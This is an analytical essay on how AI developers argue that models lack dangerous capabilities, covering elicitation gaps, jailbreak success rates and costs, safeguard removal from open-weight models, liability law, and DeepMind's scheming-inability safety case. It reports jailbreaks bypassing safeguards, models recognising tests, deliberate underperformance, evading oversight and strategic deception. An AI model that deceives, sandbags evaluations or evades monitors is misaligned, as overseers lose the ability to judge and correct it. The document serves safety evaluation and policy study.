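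If practice tasks are easier than real ones, a model that fails the practice tasks is even less likely to manage a real attack, which helps the developer's case. But a criminal can accept a success rate far below the 80% that an employer who wants dependable work would require. If each attempt at an exploit has an independent 10% chance of working, 22 attempts give the criminal about a 90% chance of at least one success.

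Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. This undermines tests of behaviour most, because a model may be more careful when it thinks people are watching. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, although METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5.

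### Whether past gaps can set a margin

In the earlier example of a safety margin, a developer allowed for its model's score to double from 10% to 20%. That margin would have been too small for Kojima's results, which were about four times the original scores, and for Naptime's, which were three and twenty times the originals. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised average scores to between 1.1 and just over 2 times the score on the first answer, and a doubling would have covered almost all of these gains.

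So the right margin depends heavily on how good the first test was. A developer has good reason to expect a large gap between the test score and what the model can do if it asked each question once, with no tools, and less reason if it used a strong scaffold, long runs, many attempts and further training. No single multiple of the score fits both cases, and a model that scores 0% gets no margin because any multiple of 0% is still 0%.

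How far testing falls short also depends on the kind of task. For medical questions like those in HealthBench, there is decent evidence that longer runs add little, though a developer would still have to allow for repeated attempts. For ordinary software tasks, a developer that already tests with a competent scaffold and a large budget can cite METR's comparison and the small differences between coding scaffolds as evidence that its tests fall only slightly short. But these results are averages over a few models, so they are weaker evidence about an unusual task on which one model improves suddenly.

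For cyberattacks, the evidence does not support a fixed margin. Scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off. The developer can instead test with at least as much computation as the attacker in its risk model could afford. It would then need a margin only for cheaper computation and better tools. For tasks that depend on judgement, there is no reliable trend from which to calculate a margin.

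The *Singapore Consensus* describes measuring precisely enough to reduce the need for large safety margins as an open area of research. Developers also use different elicitation methods, which makes it hard to compare their results and learn how far testing usually falls short of what a model can do.

### How long a result stays valid

METR's doubling time describes successive models. A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year, so a developer should not assume that its next model will fail the tasks its current one fails. The trend does not apply to a model already on sale, which improves only if the developer changes it, people find better ways to use it, or they can afford to run it for longer.

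How quickly that happens is much less clear. The studies of scaffolds and computation compared set-ups over a short period rather than following one model for years. Gundlach and colleagues say they lack the data to show how scaffolds have improved over time. They expect scaffolds to remain important, but think that scaffolds may soon stop improving much, or that more powerful models may build whatever tools they need.

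There is therefore little basis for saying that a test result stays valid for six months or a year. It makes more sense to tie its validity to events. If somebody publishes a scaffold that doubles scores on similar tasks, or finds a much cheaper way to run the model, the developer should repeat the tests. Repeating them might take a few days if a program can score the answers. The new results would also show how much a fixed model's score changes over time, which would be better evidence for a margin than comparisons between different models.

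A developer cannot safely fill the gap with published research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the language models tested in thousands of papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, and the difference was growing by about 4 points a year. The testing dates were often estimates, and in the papers that gave a date, the median difference was only 3.5 points.

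Many papers also left out the model's settings. Only 21% of full papers on models that can reason at length before answering reported whether that feature was on. Yet about half of all abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A developer that cites a paper saying AI cannot write working exploits may be relying on a test of an old model with reasoning turned off.

### When somebody finds the capability later

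Suppose the worm company's model solves 2% of a set of exploit-writing exercises before release, and six months later a criminal uses the model to write a worm. Whether the company could reasonably have expected this depends partly on how the criminal used the model.

The company has a weak case if a user simply ran the model for longer, made more attempts, or used a scaffold that was already popular before the release. In the first two cases, the company's own records may show that the score was still rising when the testers stopped. One developer promises in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to fine-tune models, connect them to useful tools and match the resources of the people likely to misuse them. A company that tested with a bare prompt would compare badly with that.

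The company's position is better if the criminal used a scaffold that appeared after the release, because nobody could have tested with it. But researchers have published examples since at least 2022 of new tools bringing out abilities that earlier tests missed, so the company should have known this could happen. It could not reasonably have treated 2% as a permanent limit, and should have allowed for some improvement and watched for new tools.

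Experts could honestly disagree about how much improvement the company should have allowed for. The victims would point to Naptime, where a score rose from 5% to 100%. The company could answer that those models had started without tools, while its own model had a good scaffold, a large budget and further training, and still failed. It could add that in the 2026 comparisons, switching between competent coding scaffolds changed success rates by less than ten percentage points. If the model's score had also levelled off well before the testers stopped, a sudden jump to 90% would have surprised most people who knew the evidence.

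The company in that position can argue, with some justification, that the size of the jump was unforeseeable. Its defense is weaker if the victims need to show only that the model could foreseeably give some useful help with a worm. A model that solves 2% of exploit exercises can already write an exploit occasionally, and one may be enough for a criminal who can check which attempts work.

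## Whether a model counts as capable when its safeguards can be broken

Suppose the worm company's tests had instead shown that its model could write working worms. The staff train the model to refuse and add a filter that blocks requests for malicious software. They then spend several weeks trying to get past these safeguards, and fail. If the company now says that its product cannot write a worm, that may be true of the model and its safeguards together, but the model itself could still write one if somebody got past the safeguards or removed them.

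Anthropic sells one model as two products. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is more effective than any other model for finding and exploiting software flaws, whereas Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". Since the underlying model is the same, the safeguards must be what keeps Fable 5's users from reaching those capabilities. On biology, however, Anthropic described the model without its safeguards, writing that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. The company released the next version in the same two forms, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains.

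Three days after the June release, the US government imposed export controls on both products. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both products for everyone. It then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write code demonstrating the same exploit. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the Commerce Secretary also confirmed the change, according to Fortune (2026).

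According to Anthropic, the researchers had bypassed a safeguard without reaching any ability that set the model apart. The company has since drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic would first assess how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and then how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can find it. If a jailbreak let a model discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, it would have rated as serious then. Today it would rate zero, even though the model's ability is the same, because every scanner now detects the flaw and the jailbreak gives an attacker no uplift.

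### How hard safeguards are to break

Whether a jailbreak is a practicable way to reach a capability depends on how much work it takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in each system it tested, and the jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. But some systems had become much harder to break. An expert using a publicly known weakness broke one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Breaking the same kind of safeguards in another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new attack.

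Progress was much slower at some developers and on subjects other than biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the leader of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. The institute thinks the differences come mostly from how much effort each developer puts into its defences. The worm company therefore could not use its record on biology, or another developer's record, as evidence about worms.

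Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes trials of filters that the company trained on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company also offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got detailed answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

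The first trial did not rule out the second result. By the same calculation as for the 300 failed worm attempts, 3,000 hours without a success put the 95% upper bound at about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The second trial's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well below that bound. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. Anthropic also notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because a program told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and the company left the filters unchanged all week.

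In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported on a stronger version of the classifiers. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute's red team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and reports that the jailbreak was universal, working on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

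Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better at its launch in June. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a specific task. In Anthropic's own automated tests, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8.

In July the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. They call this result "not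 a certificate of safety" because they ran only some of the existing attacks and a skilled attacker could do better.

The most recent figures count single successes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. It also gives results from a November 2026 red-teaming contest, in which 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts on the hardest model and six on the easiest. But a single success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak to somebody who needs help with every stage of writing a worm.

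A developer can also make a product safer without making the underlying model safer, or the reverse. In its cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. Yet Sol was one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break, probably because OpenAI had strengthened the filters around it. Someone who obtained a copy of Sol without those filters would face only the model's own refusals, which are the weaker defence.

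### What a filter can and cannot guarantee

Developers may never be able to make such filters perfect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies filters that check a model's inputs or outputs but cannot look inside the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a realistic time, it shows that no efficient input filter can catch every harmful request and that output filters face similar barriers. The UK AI Security Institute notes that, in practice, a filter is often a weaker model than the one it guards, so it may fail to understand an exchange that the guarded model understands.

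The theorem is about what is possible in principle, much like the theorems on hidden backdoors. It does not show that an ordinary criminal could construct a request that gets past the safeguards. It also does not cover staff who review conversations and close accounts, or safeguards that monitor the model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer system includes one such safeguard, a detector that takes little compute to run.

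In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that it expects people to find universal ones eventually. Its stated aim was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. Evidence from red-teaming can support a claim to have met that aim. The data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template has $1,000 and several weeks, so the analyst could easily afford a jailbreak that costs $58 to find but not one that costs $14,000.

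Breaking a model's safeguards may not stay difficult, because the difficulty is in finding a jailbreak, and anyone can copy a published one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can at least block a jailbreak once it learns of it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also causes more harmless programming requests to be refused.

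The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability eventually becomes available in models without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models are still valuable because they delay misuse, which gives other people time to prepare, for instance by repairing the software that a worm would attack.

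Breaking a safeguard can also leave an attacker with a less capable model. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced its model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. But the institute's universal jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, so a developer cannot rely on jailbreaks to weaken a model.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release a model's weights, which lets anyone run and retrain a copy. The institute found that people can cheaply remove trained refusals from such models and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot repair copies that others already hold. The developer therefore has to show that the model itself is not dangerous, rather than that the product is safe with its safeguards in place.

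OpenAI tried to show this in August 2025, before it released the weights of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, giving it web access. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises in a setting where it could write code and act on its own.

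In both fields, the retrained models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in its safety policy. Gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model.

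OpenAI's result is far better evidence than a refusal rate. The test is close to the fine-tuning test that Clymer and colleagues recommend, and few criminals could retrain a model as well as OpenAI can. But the company set the danger level, ran the tests and had its own advisory group review them. It tested only two fields, so the result has little bearing on fraud or manipulation. The result also has to hold indefinitely, because nobody can recall the weights if a better training method appears. Comparing the model with other open models has a further weakness, because if every developer may add slightly to what is already available, a series of releases could add a lot.

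In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous knowledge out of the text they used to train their models. An attacker then has to find the material and teach it to the model, rather than just undo a refusal. The paper presents filtering as a way to give open models safeguards that are hard to tamper with.

The UK AI Security Institute says there is early evidence that filtering training data can remove harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but that it is unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice. An attacker who has the missing documents can put them in the prompt or train the model on them, so filtering protects best where those documents are hard to find or understand. It probably works better for biology than for computer worms, because a developer can remove articles about a particular pathogen, but writing a worm mostly takes ordinary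 programming skills, which a general-purpose model has to learn anyway.

Weil thinks it plausible that a court would hold the original developer of an open model liable if somebody strips its safeguards and uses it to do harm, even if the copy is somewhat modified. In a negligence case, the developer could hardly call the modification unforeseeable, since people routinely remove safeguards from open models. SB 1047 had its own rule on modification by third parties.

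### Published jailbreaks as notice

Developers of closed models also cannot persuasively argue that nobody could have expected someone to get past their safeguards. Jailbreaks of such models have been published, the UK AI Security Institute has reported that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested, and some developers have predicted that people will break theirs.

The developer might argue instead that this particular jailbreak was new. That resembles the argument that failed in *Hughes*, where the House of Lords held that a known source of danger had merely behaved in an unexpected way. A court might prefer the reasoning in *Doughty* if it thought the new method was completely unlike earlier ones, but jailbreaks are a familiar danger, whereas the eruption of asbestos cement in that case was not.

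A developer's own safeguards are also evidence of what it expected. Anthropic's published list of requests that Fable 5's filters should block includes developing worms and other self-spreading software. A company with such a list plainly anticipated that customers might ask for a worm. Having the list is still better than not having it, because a company that never considered worms would look worse.

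Not every report of a jailbreak gives a developer notice of danger. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that after a researcher published what he said was a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another source and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A reasonable developer would investigate such a report but would not have to withdraw its model. A broad jailbreak that anyone can copy and that still works on the next model, as happened with DeepSeek, is much stronger evidence that the developer knew or should have known of a problem and did not act on it.

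A jury that accepts that the company should have expected jailbreaks still has to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable. Weil predicted in 2024 that a developer that did all the standard training, testing and red-teaming would probably not be liable if somebody jailbroke its model to run a massive internet scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Courts look for a missing precaution. For example, they ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

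It has since become easier to point to a missing precaution. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences other developers already use, and says that existing defences would have stopped every kind of attack that worked in its tests. Defences have also become cheaper. Anthropic's first filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, while the newer ones add about 1% and refuse only 0.05% of harmless queries. If the worm company's model cost $24 to break when a rival's cost more than $14,000, jurors would want to know why the company had not done what its rival did. But the company would have a good defence, even though its safeguards failed, if the criminal had needed hundreds of hours and a method that surprised every expert.

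### The criminal's own choice

A developer may accept all this and still argue that the criminal alone is responsible. He decided to attack somebody, lied to the model or disguised his requests, and kept trying until the safeguards failed. People do not normally blame a safe's manufacturer when a burglar drills through the door. Lawyers say that a deliberate wrongdoer breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case also relies on the user's conduct, though the user, Adam Raine, was the person harmed and not a criminal attacking strangers.

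The victims can answer that the safeguard was meant to stop this kind of wrongdoer. The worm company installed a filter because it expected some people to ask for worms and knew they would keep trying after the first refusal. If deliberate wrongdoing always broke the chain of causation, nobody could be liable for neglecting a precaution against crime. This fits the trend van der Merwe and colleagues describe, in which foreseeable misuse does not relieve the defendant of liability. Likewise, buyers would blame the safe's manufacturer if the door opened with a trick that had been on the internet for a year.

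Weil also contrasts AI models with guns. Nobody knows how to make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers can and do build safeguards that allow some uses and block others. A developer is therefore better able than a gun manufacturer to prevent criminal use, and has less reason to treat a criminal's choices as outside its responsibility.

The victims' answer allows their claim to continue but does not prove that the company was careless. They would also have to show that a better filter would have prevented the worm. FAR.AI expects that an attacker will probably try several other models if one refuses. The company could therefore argue that the criminal would have gone to a competitor whose model cost $24 to break. To make that argument convincing, it would have to show that the competitor's model could have written the same worm, much as Anthropic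 in June tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report.

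## What happened when developers claimed, or declined to claim, that a capability was absent

Some developers have argued publicly that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while others have said they could not tell. Google DeepMind made the most explicit of these arguments in 2025. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

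### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind assumed that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says the model would have to evade oversight as well as a top human expert could, but would need only a basic ability to work out where and how it is running and to use that knowledge. DeepMind then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If the assumption and the claim are both true, the model could not have caused severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

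DeepMind needed to show only that one of the two abilities was missing, because harm would require both. Its argument would be much weaker if either ability alone were enough for severe harm. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being wrong about each ability (an invented figure) and the mistakes are independent. If harm requires both abilities, the developer's conclusion is wrong only if it is mistaken about both, which has a 4% chance. If either ability were enough, the developer would have to show that both were missing, and the chance of at least one mistake would be 36%.

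DeepMind gave the model five stealth challenges and eleven on situational awareness. In one stealth challenge, the model worked as a customer-support agent that had to close as many tickets as possible while following company rules, and the testers measured whether it could cut corners without an overseer noticing. The awareness challenges tested whether the model noticed facts about its own set-up that affected its task. The model solved two challenges of each kind. It failed all 50 attempts at each of eight awareness challenges but did about as well as people on two stealth challenges, so the argument rested mostly on the awareness results.

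Fifty failures are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as about 6%, by the calculation used earlier for 300 attempts at a worm. The result is more convincing than that figure suggests, because the model failed eight different challenges and often could not work out its situation or plan ahead.

Outsiders could not examine any of this when Google launched the model in late March 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. DeepMind's safety case followed in May.

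### What the outside reviewers found

Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and model testing reviewed the case and published their findings in April 2026. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, under which a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They also set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

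They praised DeepMind for making a clear claim about inability, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model had good aims. They also praised it for being more open about its reasoning and doubts than most developers, and for publishing its tests so that other people could run them.

The reviewers first criticized the wording of the claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without such a figure, nobody can say how strong the evidence needs to be.

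DeepMind had not described the deployment either. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software that people normally connect to it. The reviewers sketched a typical internal system with eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested one. The untested ones matter because stored notes or standing instructions could give a model information about its situation that it would not have worked out alone.

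DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but did not name a measurable event after which it would stop holding. The reviewers thought this especially risky because planning and situational awareness also make a model more useful to customers. DeepMind was therefore working to improve the same abilities that its conclusion assumed were absent.

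The most serious problem was the claim that a model would need top human-level stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis to support this. They also noted that a model can work faster than an employee, produce more than people can check, and repeat the same flaw in every copy.

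They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases one bad change got past ordinary controls without exceptional stealth.

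DeepMind could fairly answer that these were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. A saboteur would also have had to get the change past colleagues. But if colleagues miss honest mistakes, they may also miss a deliberate change that looks like one. CrowdStrike is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a saboteur needs *top human-level* stealth, but it doesn't show that a saboteur needs no stealth.

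The reviewers also asked whether the test results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was performing as well as it could on the tests.

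This is a demanding standard for what may have been a research paper. The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, but they could not tell whether it had. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a partial answer. Google reran the tests on the newer model, which solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Google called the approach exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to the results.

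Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Some of Google's later documents bear on the reviewers' concerns but are not a reply to them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out ten days before the review, adds a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level may still be acceptable if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if Google judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations needed to cause significant harm. The second option would rest on a claim about what the model will do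 rather than what it can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in biology tests and another on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control.

A sceptical outsider would probably accept part of DeepMind's case. The awareness results are decent evidence that this model, in spring 2025, would have been bad at sabotage. But they do not show that severe harm always requires both abilities, and an outsider who doubted that would have no reason to accept the conclusion for a model connected to more tools, or for the next model.

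### Decisions to assume the capability

In May 2025, the same month as DeepMind's safety case, Anthropic by contrast released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not determined that the model needed them. These protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg) quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had been able to rule them out for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

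Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy requires the stricter level when a model reaches the threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Besides filters, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be noticed before finishing.

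The evidence Anthropic lists includes a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, red-teaming by experts, and virology tasks. Anthropic later said that, because of better results on its evaluations, it could no longer confidently rule out a significant boost to people with basic scientific training.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that can research a question over many steps, use a web browser and run code. OpenAI rated it "High" for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this and called the rating precautionary. It used almost the same words when it gave GPT-5 the same rating. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting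 before it had proof.

A sceptic has little reason to doubt these admissions, because the added protections cost money and sometimes block harmless requests. The companies' other claims are harder to check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4. A post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels work. Either way, outsiders cannot check whether a model falls below ASL-4 without a published definition.

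OpenAI's disclosures have similar gaps. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the product independently, but OpenAI did not disclose the exercises it used to test for hacking ability. In a separate post, also called *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic who read the system card complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its strictest required security controls in place. The critic added that, even if OpenAI had said so, the claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

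If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it places the model in a formal category for such cases and adds protections as if it had. In 2025, Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the dangerous level for biological and similar weapons, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not.

Google then revised its framework. Deep Think had crossed the early-warning threshold for these weapons. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the revised threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory-biology questions. Google says the revised framework better matches real-world harm, and it may be right, because a model can answer questions well without being able to help somebody make a weapon. Google also kept its protections in place. But an outsider would want to see both models measured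 against the same threshold before accepting that the danger had decreased.

A company that has said it cannot rule out a capability would struggle to argue later that misuse of it was unforeseeable, though it can point to its extra protections as evidence of reasonable care. Similarly, Google sets the danger levels in its framework by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. If a harm followed one of those paths, Google would already have called it foreseeable.

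Anthropic has since moved its claim of absence to a higher threshold. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

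More tests of the same kind would not remove that doubt. Experts can check a model's advice about a known weapon against what they know works, but they have nothing to check it against for a weapon that does not exist yet. Early-warning lines, like any safety margin, may also give too little warning if an ability improves suddenly. A sceptic could accept Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.2 and still have little confidence that the company would notice in time if the next model were different.

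### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much the models helped, which none of these decisions had settled. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half could use only the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 towards the end, and they ran without the filters that block dangerous requests.

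Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them safety training and a stocked laboratory, but did not tell them which methods or materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

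Results on individual tasks and steps mostly favoured the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the group with models. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced success, to 2.62.

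The trial was too small for a developer to cite its main result as proof that its model gives novices no uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with a model to the rate without one ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices can finish without a model, the results are compatible with about 17% finishing with one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but far fewer people finished in either group, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of success.

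The trial makes very large effects unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. It is also good evidence that a model's high score on a biology benchmark does not guarantee success in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial provides only limited evidence about an actual attempt to make a weapon. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones, so a criminal would have a harder time than they did. But a criminal might also have more than eight weeks, better prompting skills or specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. An average over 77 people is also weak evidence about the rare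 person who gets unusual value from a model.

The trial does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to add protections. They had said they were unsure whether a model *could* give meaningful help, and an improvement of two and a half times would be meaningful. The trial also does not support an inability argument for any later model. Google cited early results from a similar randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but the Google model in that trial was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

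The result helps a developer more on causation. Five people completed the core tasks without a model, so a developer could argue that a particular criminal might have managed without one too. A sceptical outsider could trust these figures more than most in the field, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The three companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

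### The end of inability arguments for cyberattacks

With the right tools, a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, using programming skills that developers want it to have, but it cannot grow cells for a novice. These differences probably help explain why developers of the strongest models could no longer argue that their models were incapable of cyberattacks while they were still debating whether the same argument held for biology.

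The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described models as approaching human-level ability at cyberattacks in some scenarios.

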